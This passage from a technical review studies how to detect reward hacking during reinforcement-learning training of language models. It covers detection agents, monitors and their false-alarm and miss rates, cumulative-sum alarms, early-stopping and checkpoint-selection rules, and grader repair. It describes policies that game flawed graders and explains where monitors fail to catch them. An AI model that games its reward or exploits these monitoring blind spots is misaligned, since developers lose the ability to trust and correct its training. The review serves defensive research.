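It is less clear that the specialised agent is better than a general one. Claude Code, using the same underlying model, had a total error of 198 steps against the detection agent's 120, but one run accounts for the difference. In the instruction run that rewarded particular words, Claude Code was 104 steps late and the detection agent 16. Over the other five runs, Claude Code had the smaller total error, 94 steps against 104, although the detection agent's alarms still fell less far outside the intervals.

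A detector can also date an exploit accurately but misidentify it. The detection agent running on Qwen3.5-397B dated the self-praise in medical answers to step 459, one step early, but called it a format template. A developer who trusted that description might have fixed the wrong part of the grader.

The fixed monitors missed all three medical runs, perhaps partly because they read so few responses. When 20% of responses contain an exploit, a sample of three has only a 49% chance of including one. But the exploits later became much more common, so small samples can't fully explain the misses. The fixed monitors also judge each step separately, so they can't compare answers with earlier ones. An invitation to ask more questions is ordinary politeness at the end of a medical answer, and it is suspicious only to a reader who knows that earlier answers lacked it.

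The dates from the monitor without the reward also varied widely across repeated attempts at the same run, with a standard deviation of about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the best detection agent. However, the agent used about 17 times as many tokens, and the contest doesn't show how well a monitor would do with the same number of tokens.

The contest makes the agents look better than they would in a live run, for two reasons. First, the reported dates are averages over repeated attempts where available, so early and late errors can cancel. Second, and more important, the agents could read responses from long after the onset. An agent that dated the onset to step 482 did so in hindsight, and might have needed another 50 or 100 steps of evidence. The contest therefore measures how well detectors date exploitation, but not how late their alarms would be.

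How much a late alarm matters also depends on how quickly the exploit spreads. Claude Code with Opus dated the onset of the medical closing phrases 19 steps late, by which time almost 60% of high-scoring responses contained them. The same delay would have made little difference for the format, which spread slowly.

Wang, Hao and colleagues did not run the detectors on the two settings without exploitation, so the contest gives no false-alarm rate. The detection agent is allowed to finish without raising an alarm, but a detector that always found something suspicious would not have been penalized. Two clean runs would also have been too few to estimate the rate well. A detector that raised no alarm on either could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78% per run, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 clean runs without a single false alarm.

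### How false alarms accumulate

If a detector wrongly flags a clean checkpoint with probability f, and its errors at different checkpoints are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checkpoints is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The Evaluator Stress Test rewrites responses to check whether their scores are due to format. Akter and colleagues measured its false-positive rate as 6.2% on single responses. If each checkpoint had the same rate, a clean run with 10 checkpoints would have a 47% chance of a false alarm. The actual rate for a checkpoint depends on how many responses the developer tests and how many flags it takes to raise an alarm.

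In their experiments on correcting exploitation during training, Akter and colleagues intervened when the detector flagged more than 10% of the responses in a batch. If every response were clean and the errors were independent, a batch of 50 would exceed that limit at 8.8% of checkpoints, and a run of 10 checkpoints would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. With 200 responses, the figures drop to 1.3% and 12%. Testing more responses at each checkpoint therefore reduces false alarms effectively, as long as chance causes most of the errors.

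Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are unlikely to be independent, because the policy changes little from one to the next and developers often reuse the same prompts. Suppose a false flag at one checkpoint raises the chance of another at the next from 6.2% to 50%, while the overall rate stays at 6.2%. A run of 10 clean checkpoints still averages 0.62 false flags, but they come in clusters. The table shows the chance of a false alarm in such a run under two alarm rules.

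| Alarm sounds after | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 47% | 31% |
| Two flags in a row | 3% | 15% |

Correlation makes the simple rule look better, since fewer runs contain any false flag. But it removes much of the benefit of waiting for a second flag, as a cautious developer probably would. If an innocent change persists, such as longer answers after a move to harder problems, the detector may be wrong at every later checkpoint, and waiting for more flags won't help.

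### Precision depends on how common exploitation is

How far a developer should trust an alarm depends partly on how many of their runs involve exploitation. In CHERRL, the policy exploited the grader in 75% of settings because the researchers had designed the setup to produce exploitation. Suppose an alarm sounds in every run with exploitation and in 47% of clean runs. Then 86% of alarms are correct if 75% of runs involve exploitation, but only 10% are correct if 5% of runs do.

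When single responses are flagged, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common gaming is. At the stress test's error rates, about 72% of flags would be correct if 17% of responses were gamed, as in the sample of Akter and colleagues, but only 11% would be correct if 1% were gamed.

The false-positive rate varies greatly between monitors. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) had six language models read 5,021 finished transcripts from six public datasets and estimate the probability that each response was reward hacking. With a common threshold of 50%, the models wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of clean responses. If 1% of responses were exploits, at most 31% of flags would be correct for the model with the lowest false-positive rate and at most 3% for the model with the highest, even if both caught every exploit.

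Monitors also miss more exploits on some tasks than on others. The four strongest monitors with complete results caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer of the exploits in two datasets where agents used tools over many turns. Those datasets also differ in transcript length and in the kinds of exploit they contain, so tool use may not be the cause. The lower detection rate is still a concern for developers who train agents on long tasks, where people are least able to read everything themselves.

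A monitor's recall can vary even when its false-positive rate is set in advance. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) chose thresholds at which monitors flagged 2% of clean coding solutions. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5, monitoring without access to the reasoning, caught 86% of the hacks by gpt-oss-20b but only 61% of those by models with earlier character training. Most of the difference arose because the models hacked on different tasks.

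The 2% false-positive rate is an estimate from 187 clean solutions, about four of which were flagged. The true rate could be from about 0.6% to 5%. All 187 solutions came from models that had not yet learned to hack in reinforcement learning. Training may change how clean solutions look, which could change the false-positive rate.

### Alarms that add up weak evidence

Instead of judging each checkpoint separately, a developer can add up small deviations over time. The cumulative-sum alarm, which engineers use to detect faults in industrial processes, does this with a running total:

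S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the reading at step t, measured in standard deviations above its normal level. Subtracting the allowance k, often 0.5, at every step keeps small fluctuations from building up, and the total S can't go below zero. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit h. The invented readings below use k = 0.5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
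| z | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

With h = 4, the alarm sounds at step 8, although no single reading is even two standard deviations above normal.

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If exploitation raises the average reading to δ, the total grows by about δ − k per step and reaches the limit h after roughly h ÷ (δ − k) steps. For a rise of one standard deviation, that is 8 steps with h = 4 and 10 steps with h = 5. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, the time before a false alarm averages about 340 steps with h = 4 and 930 with h = 5. Two extra steps of delay make false alarms almost three times as rare. Even with h = 5, a clean run of 1,000 steps would have about a two in three chance of at least one false alarm.

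These figures assume the developer knows the normal level exactly. An estimate from 20 early readings has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the average wait for a false alarm falls from 340 steps to about 90. Correlated readings also make false alarms more frequent, because a run of high readings adds to the total at every step.

Akter and colleagues use a short baseline of this kind in another part of their detector, one that tracks how well the judge agrees with human ratings. This part gives a warning when agreement falls more than two standard deviations below the baseline. If the baseline were exact and the readings normally distributed, chance alone would cause a warning at 2.3% of checkpoints. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from the five checkpoints in their calibration phase raises that rate to about 7%.

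### Why a rising reward causes false alarms

The cumulative sum is designed for a quantity that stays level unless something goes wrong, but training is supposed to raise the reward. Suppose the pass rate in a clean run rises by 6 percentage points every 100 steps, and the readings have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each step adds 0.02 standard deviations to the average reading. After 25 steps, real improvement exceeds the allowance of 0.5 standard deviations, and the cumulative sum raises a false alarm by about step 45.

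A developer could first subtract the expected improvement, but nobody knows in advance exactly how fast a policy will learn. If the developer estimates the trend from the run itself, the estimate can include a slow exploit, as it might have with the rigid format in CHERRL.

A better signal to track is one that should stay level in a clean run, such as the difference between two graders' scores for the same responses or the share of responses that a monitor flags. Neither is perfectly stable. For example, if a pass-or-fail grader makes random errors, the difference can shrink as the policy improves, which would delay the alarm.

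Simpler alarms have the same difficulty. *Reward hacking proxy*, part of the documentation for the open-source monitoring tool rlwatch, describes a check on how much rewards vary within a step. The tool measures the variance over 20 early steps and warns when a later step's variance is more than three times as high. The idea is that rewards spread out when some rollouts exploit the grader and others don't.

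For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). If a policy starts with a pass rate of 5%, real progress to 20% raises the variance from 0.0475 to 0.16, more than three times the baseline, and sets off a warning. If it starts at 40%, the variance is 0.24 and cannot exceed 0.25, so exploitation cannot trigger the check. The documentation suggests a higher multiplier for rewards of this type, which would prevent the false alarm but not the miss.

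A second check tests whether individual rewards form two clusters. Pass-or-fail rewards always do, so the check is useful only for graders that give a range of scores. Its default significance level is 0.05, and because it runs at every step, it could produce an average of up to 50 false warnings in a clean run of 1,000 steps. The documentation gives no measured error rates for either check.

### What the evaluations leave out

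The studies differ too much in design for their error rates to be ranked. The table compares the main evaluations of alarms and forecasts by what they tested.

| Evaluation | Clean comparison | Exploits | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Two clean runs, not shown to the detectors | Four planted biases | 4 billion parameters |
| Akter and colleagues | Responses that people labelled clean | Existing weaknesses of two judges | 70 billion |
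| TRACE | Matched training without the exploit | Planted leaks and grader faults | 14 billion |
| Beigi and colleagues | Training with repaired tests or random rewards | Three known holes | 32 billion |
| Deng and colleagues | None, as every run had a loophole | Two known loopholes | 4 billion |
| EleutherAI | Ten negative cases, eight from unrelated training data | Planted exploits of many kinds | 20 billion |

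The most serious gap is that existing evidence doesn't give the share of clean runs in which an alarm would sound. Developers need to know this share before they let an alarm interrupt training. Labelled clean responses give only a false-positive rate for responses, and a matched clean run shows only whether a signal stays level in that one case. Developers could estimate the share with fairly little effort by replaying an alarm on the logs of old runs, but they would first have to establish that those runs were clean.

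The researchers had planted or already knew about most of the exploits. The CHERRL contest is stricter than most because the detectors didn't know which feature earned the bonus, but the detection agent's tools include checks for familiar kinds of shortcut. EleutherAI made its 16 forecasts about exploits it had chosen itself, and it warns that a model may find others that nobody is monitoring. Akter and colleagues are the main exception, since their policies exploited weaknesses that the judges already had, but their stress test looks specifically for exploits that depend on format.

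Model size matters because a stronger policy may find subtler exploits or describe them less openly. The largest model in the table is a 70-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family, which is now several generations old. Error rates from these experiments may not carry over to current frontier models, and it isn't obvious whether they would overstate or understate the errors on those models.

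Few of the studies measure how much onset varies between repeated runs. Deng and colleagues did, and found that even medians of five runs differed by about a quarter. Wang, Hao and colleagues report no repeated training runs for their settings. If onsets in CHERRL vary as much, a second set of runs could easily change the order of the three features that emerged at steps 68, 91 and 116.

### Signals tested together

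Combining signals can reduce misses or false alarms, but a simple rule seldom reduces both. Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. If the alarm sounds when either detector fires, recall rises to 96%, but the false-positive rate almost doubles, to 9.8%. If it sounds only when both fire, the false-positive rate falls to 0.25%, but recall falls to 64%.

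Detectors often fail on the same cases, as the full detector of Akter and colleagues shows. On exploits that depend on format, the stress test alone had a recall of 76%, the comparison of judge and human ratings 48%, and the full combination 79%. If the first two had made independent errors and either could raise the alarm, those two alone would have caught 88%. On confident falsehoods, the combination caught 72% and the ratings comparison alone caught 70%. The main benefit of combining detectors was that one system could catch several kinds of exploit, with only a small gain on each.

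Adding a signal can also fail to help. When Wang, Hao and colleagues gave their fixed monitor the proxy reward as well as the reasoning, it still missed the same three runs, and its total error on the other runs rose from 217 steps to 300. The increase may be due to chance, because the monitor's answers varied so much between attempts.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a coding model's activations with simple features of its finished code and tests. Given two responses to the same problem, one with a shortcut and one without, the combined detector scored the one with the shortcut higher 99.7% of the time. This measure uses no threshold, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

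Their experiments also show that a detector can miss exploits because of how researchers labelled its training data. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits ranked an attempt, successful or not, above a clean response between 13% and 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on all attempts, including failed ones, raised this to at least 96%. Failed attempts may matter for early warning because they earn the policy no reward and so don't show up in the reward curve.

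Beigi and colleagues tracked a policy's reasoning, answers and activations, but their forecast used only the answers and the current exploit share. None of these studies combines reward, response length, monitor flags and activations in a single alarm and counts how often it sounds in clean runs.

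## Do these signals tell developers when to stop training?

A gold score that developers measure often can show them which checkpoint to keep and when further training is probably wasted. The other signals are less reliable, and most of them justify investigating the run rather than stopping it. Even when a signal correctly detects exploitation, developers can often get a better model by repairing the grader than by stopping.

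### Keeping the best checkpoint

The simplest stopping rule requires only a gold score and storage for checkpoints. Developers evaluate the policy at regular intervals, save each checkpoint, and stop after a set number of evaluations (the "patience") without a new best score. They then keep the best checkpoint and discard the rest.

Yang and colleagues didn't use such a rule in their rubric experiments, but their curves allow a rough estimate of its effect. With evaluations every 20 steps and a patience of three, a developer would have stopped about 60 steps after the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked, skipping at least half of a 600-step run. The saved checkpoint would have scored 31.2% on the medical pair, compared with an average of 28.2% for late checkpoints, and 67.5% on the science pair, compared with 50.4%.

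On the science pair, keeping the best checkpoint also worked better than Rubric Dropout, the proposed remedy of leaving random criteria out of the reward. The best dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training, about ten points below the peak of the ordinary run. Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak, which matters less to a developer who can see the peak and return to that checkpoint.

Frequent gold evaluations are expensive, however. The science run went through its 29,418 prompts about 1.3 times with 16 rollouts each, so the training judge graded about 610,000 responses. In thirty evaluations on the full 703-prompt benchmark, the gold judge graded only about 21,000, but at 20 times the price per response, this would cost about two thirds as much as the training judge's grading. The true share is probably lower, because the training rubrics are longer. Evaluating every 40 steps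 would halve the cost of the gold evaluations, but a stopping rule with a patience of three would then need 120 steps to end training.

### Stopping without a gold judge

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge at all. They show the policy the rubric for a prompt, sample ten responses, and compute how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

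gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

If a typical token has a log-probability of −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes what it would write if given the rubric. The gap stopped closing partway through training in both runs with a weak training judge, but kept closing to the end in both runs with a strong one.

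In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the score from the panel of strong judges was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two smooth curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint. An error of 100 steps is large, though, because the medical run with the weak judge took only 200 steps to reach its best score on an external benchmark.

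Miao and colleagues, who developed the later version of InfoRM, decided when to stop training by counting statistical outliers among responses. Stopping this way gave a 7-billion-parameter model a higher win rate than either training to the end or training with a KL penalty. But they used GPT-4 both to judge the wins and to identify exploitation, so the test would miss any exploit that fools GPT-4.

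### How much patience?

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a stopping rule errs on simulated training curves. The rule ends a run when the evaluation score drops twice in a row. In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, the gold score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the others, it improved to the end, with some noise.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
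|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight declines in the gold score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every run 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The false-positive rates are too low because their denominator includes other kinds of fine-tuning job, in which exploitation was impossible. Under this count, a rule that stops every reinforcement learning run has a false-positive rate of 64.5%, even though it stops all the healthy reinforcement learning runs. When only reinforcement learning runs are counted, the two-decline rule stopped about 1 in 43 healthy runs, not 1 in 70 as Zhang and colleagues state. With the noisiest evaluations they tried, it stopped about a fifth of healthy runs and missed 30% of the declining ones.

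The rule saved less computing than one might expect from its accuracy. With an evaluation after every 15% of a run, it saved 9.9% of the planned computing, because two declines seldom appeared until the run was almost over. Evaluating after every 5% saved 24%, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. Waiting for four declines stopped only 2 of 200 runs, since few had four evaluations left after the peak.

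Real runs are likely to cause more false alarms than these simulated ones, because healthy training often reaches a plateau. If ten readings differ only by independent noise, there is a 77% chance that they contain two declines in a row. Stopping on a plateau usually does little harm, but almost any patience rule would have ended Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment during its long plateau, before the policy learned to solve the puzzles.

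Counting consecutive declines can also miss a real downward trend. Gold scores of 0.50, 0.48, 0.49, 0.46, 0.47 and 0.44 never fall twice in a row, so Zhang and colleagues' rule would let the run continue. A patience of three, which stops a run after three readings without a new high, would stop this one at the fourth reading.

### The best checkpoint looks better than it is

Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours checkpoints that were lucky in the evaluation. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint will look about 3.7 points better than it is.

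| Equally good checkpoints compared | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |

If the checkpoints do differ, part of the lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints will appear 4.2 points above average but will be only 0.8 points above it. Using the same questions for every checkpoint reduces both the noise and this bias.

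This bias could account for much of the medical saving in the rubric experiments. The standard error of one medical evaluation is at most 1.5 points, so the best of ten similar checkpoints could score up to 2.3 points too high, and the apparent saving is 3 points. On the science pair, by the same calculation, the bias could account for at most 4 of the 17 points, so most of that saving is real.

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much developers gain from choosing a checkpoint when nothing has gone badly wrong. They trained models on worked examples instead of by reinforcement learning. The best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points. But checkpoints chosen by their accuracy on about 300 mathematics questions beat the final checkpoint by an average of only 0.01 points on new questions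 (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35). Checkpoints chosen by their loss on held-out examples did 0.70 points worse than the final checkpoint.

In these runs the curve fluctuates but doesn't collapse, which is the ordinary case. A developer who sees a peak three points above the last reading should therefore check that the peak is real before discarding later training. Chang and colleagues describe a simple test. The developer splits the questions in half at random, chooses the checkpoint using one half, and compares its lead over the final checkpoint on both halves. Repeating this over many splits shows how much of the lead disappears on questions not used to choose the checkpoint.

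### How a gold score turns into a proxy

Developers who use a gold score to choose checkpoints, learning rates, data mixtures and graders are also maximising it, though more slowly than training would. Choosing among 20 checkpoints from each of 10 training recipes means taking the best of 200, which is much like best-of-n sampling with the gold score as the proxy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the result an "overfitting tax" and points out that the more candidates a search ranks, the more likely the evaluator is to overrate the winner.

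Besides luck, the gold judge may be biased. If it gives higher scores to confident writing, each decision based on those scores will slightly favour confident policies. Testing on new questions won't reveal this, because the same judge will score the answers with the same bias.

Developers therefore need a final test that has influenced none of these decisions. It should use new questions, to remove the effect of luck. Preferably, it should also use a different kind of grader, such as human experts in the relevant field, to expose the gold judge's biases. Developers should run the test once, on both the chosen checkpoint and an obvious alternative such as the last one. If they dislike the result and choose another checkpoint, the test has become part of the selection and they need a new test.

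### A rule that stops before true reward can fall

Patience rules stop training only after the gold score has dropped. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a rule that stops training before the true reward can fall. The rule needs no gold score during training, but developers must know in advance how far the proxy could be from the true reward.

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by a list of numbers, one for each pair of a state and an action, recording how often the policy takes that action in that state (with later visits counting for less). A reward function is a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the policy's expected reward. A policy is therefore a point in space, and a reward function is a direction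 in which some points lie further along than others. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, like a cut gem in many dimensions.
2. The proxy and the true reward point in two directions with an angle θ between them. If θ is zero, they rank all policies identically.
3. Training starts inside the shape and moves in the direction of the proxy. If θ is less than 90°, true reward rises as well.
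4. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and slide along it. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the same distance brings less proxy reward than before.
5. True reward starts to fall once the path points more than 90° away from the direction of the true reward.

Let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. Training is safe as long as this sum is no more than 90°. Because φ determines how much proxy reward each unit of distance brings, developers can check the condition without knowing the true reward:

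stop when proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but its theorem is correct. The invented example below has reward vectors of length 1 and a bound of 30° on θ, so the rule stops training when the gain per unit of distance drops below 0.5.

| Part of the path | Proxy gain per unit | Angle φ | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
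|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the shape | 1.0 | 0° | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Along one side | 0.8 | 37° | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Along the next side | 0.4 | 66° | −0.11 | 0.80 |

The rule stops before the last part of the path, which avoids a possible loss of 0.11 per unit but gives up a possible gain of 0.80.

### The price of caution

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on about 30,000 combinations of small simulated environments and reward functions. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. With the rule it never fell, but the average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from 10% in randomly generated environments to 44% in a grid where the agent had to avoid a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs had large losses.

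Stopping was not always better, even when true reward would otherwise have fallen. Based on a line fitted to those cases, the rule broke even on average when the fall would have been about 21% of the full range of true reward. The fit is loose, but it suggests that this kind of caution suits tasks where a fall would be severe.

For language models, the bigger obstacle is estimating the angle between the proxy and true rewards. A language model's states include every possible partial response, so the angle depends as much on nonsense that no policy would write as on ordinary text. Developers could compare the two rewards on a sample of ordinary responses, but the dangerous differences are in exploits that the policy hasn't discovered yet. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. If the estimate is too low,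 the guarantee no longer holds. A very cautious estimate makes the rule useless, since with a bound of 80°, for example, training would stop as soon as the rate of proxy gain fell 2% below its initial level.

Later work has replaced the angle with quantities that are easier to estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues use r, the correlation between proxy and true reward over the behaviour of the base policy, and derive a lower limit on true reward that has essentially this form:

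guaranteed true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × distance from the base policy

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The distance is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when a policy does things the base policy rarely did. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a distance of 1.2, the guaranteed gain is 0.08. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.3 and the distance to 2, the guaranteed gain falls to −0.16. A developer could stop training when the guaranteed gain peaks, or train the policy to maximise it directly.

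This limit is also very conservative when a rare behaviour spreads. If a behaviour grows from 0.1% of responses to 50%, the distance is at least 15.8, and with r = 0.8 the proxy gain would have to be nearly 12 standard deviations to keep the guarantee positive. A pass-or-fail reward that starts at 40% can rise by only 1.2 standard deviations. The calculation is the same whether the rare behaviour is an exploit or a correct method that the policy has just discovered, so a developer can't use the limit to tell which is spreading.

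For best-of-n sampling, Khalaf and colleagues can locate the threshold at which true quality peaks, but they need some responses with known true rewards, so their method still requires a gold score.

### Is an alarm good enough to act on?

Suppose an alarm sounds and its precision is p. If the exploitation is real, stopping avoids some harm. If it isn't, stopping forgoes some gain. On average, stopping is better than continuing when:

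harm avoided ÷ gain forgone > (1 − p) ÷ p

Akter and colleagues report a precision of about 74% for their detector, which means about 0.35 false alarms for every true one (0.26 ÷ 0.74). At that precision, stopping is worthwhile even if the harm avoided is only a little over a third of the gain forgone. But their figure describes flags on single responses, and an alarm about a whole run can be much less precise if few runs involve exploitation. At a precision of 10%, the harm would have to be nine times the gain.

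Pausing to inspect the run changes this calculation because a developer who finds a false alarm can resume training. In the invented example below, exploitation would waste 40 GPU-days, stopping by mistake would lose 30 GPU-days' worth of progress, and an inspection takes 2 GPU-days and is always accurate.

| Precision of the alarm | Average benefit of stopping at once | Average benefit of pausing to inspect |
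|---|---|---|
| 74% | 21.8 GPU-days | 27.6 GPU-days |
| 10% | −23.0 GPU-days | 2.0 GPU-days |

With these numbers, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the alarm's precision is above 5%, so even a poor alarm can be useful if developers use it only to decide when to inspect. Real inspections are less reliable than this calculation assumes, especially for exploits that look like good answers.

Saved checkpoints make it easier to recover from stopping or continuing a run by mistake. If developers save the optimiser's state along with the model, they can resume a run they stopped by mistake and lose only time. If they continue by mistake, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, having wasted only computing. They can therefore keep training while somebody reads the rollouts, unless the policy can cause harm during training, such as an agent that can reach the live internet. In that case, developers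 should stop at once and inspect afterwards.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

When an inspection confirms exploitation, going back to an earlier checkpoint recovers the lost performance but doesn't remove the cause. In the growth model with k = 0.02, if training went back from an exploit share of 50% to a checkpoint with 1%, the share would reach 50% again after only 229 steps. Using simulation to choose a safer order of tasks, as Deng and colleagues did, could lengthen that delay, but the policy would still earn reward for the exploit.

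If developers also repair the grader, they may not need to return to a much earlier checkpoint. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, switching to a gold reward soon ended most of the exploitation without returning to an earlier checkpoint, but the policy quickly resumed it when the flawed grader came back. Returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread is therefore safer if developers aren't sure they have fixed every flaw in the grader, or if the model has begun to misbehave outside the training tasks.

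### Repairing the grader

Repair takes the most effort, but it can improve the model instead of just preserving it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, training with a stronger judge produced a better model than stopping the weak-judge run at its peak would have. The stronger judge is substantially more expensive, so a developer has to weigh its price against the value of the extra quality.

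Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria also suggests easier fixes. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a match that was too loose. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might help with either judge, though they didn't test this. Changing the judge won't help if the rubric leaves out something important.

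Developers should usually fix a grader's wrongful acceptances before its wrongful rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains models with deliberately flawed graders on tasks where a program can compute the true reward of every rollout exactly. The damage to the policy depended closely on how often a grader preferred the worse of two responses, and it rose 2.3 times as steeply when graders were too generous as when they were too strict. An audit of the grader before training predicted which of four kinds of run would follow. These tasks concern formal access rules, and a developer with an open-ended task has no exact reward to audit against.

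A repaired grader can have new flaws, so it needs a trial. *RHyVE* (2026) compares several candidate rewards by training copies of the same checkpoint for a short time, each on a different reward, and evaluating all the copies with the same measure. Because the copies start from the same state, differences in earlier training can't affect the result. Testing three candidates for 20 steps each takes as much compute as 60 ordinary steps. But a short trial can miss a slow exploit. In the growth model, an exploit that starts at 0.1% is still below 0.2% after 20 steps.

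### The case against stopping

Critics of early stopping can object that it treats the grader's flaw as if it could not be corrected. A policy's best score when trained with a bad grader may be far below what it could reach with a good one, as the medical runs show, and a developer who always stops at the peak will never discover this. Frequent stopping could also end runs just before a real improvement.

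Stopping also can't help when exploitation begins before the policy has learned the task. Moya and colleagues trained a small policy whose grader initially accepted two thirds of its responses, and varied the share of accepted responses that were exploits. When the share was 10%, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout the recorded run. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell from the start, so the best checkpoint was the untrained model.

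These objections are right that stopping is not a remedy, but it still limits losses while developers look for one. In a run like Moya and colleagues' last one, stopping early loses nothing of value and saves the rest of the computing budget for a better grader. If no better grader is available or affordable, the best checkpoint is the best model the developer can get from that run.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest pausing training when their rule can no longer guarantee that true reward will rise. The developer then collects more information about the true reward, for example from human experts, uses it to correct the proxy, and resumes training until the guarantee fails again. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the best possible policy if the corrections become accurate enough. Real feedback may never be that accurate, but the same procedure works with an ordinary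 gold score. When the score falls, the developer studies the responses on which the gold and training graders disagree, repairs the training grader, and resumes from the best checkpoint.
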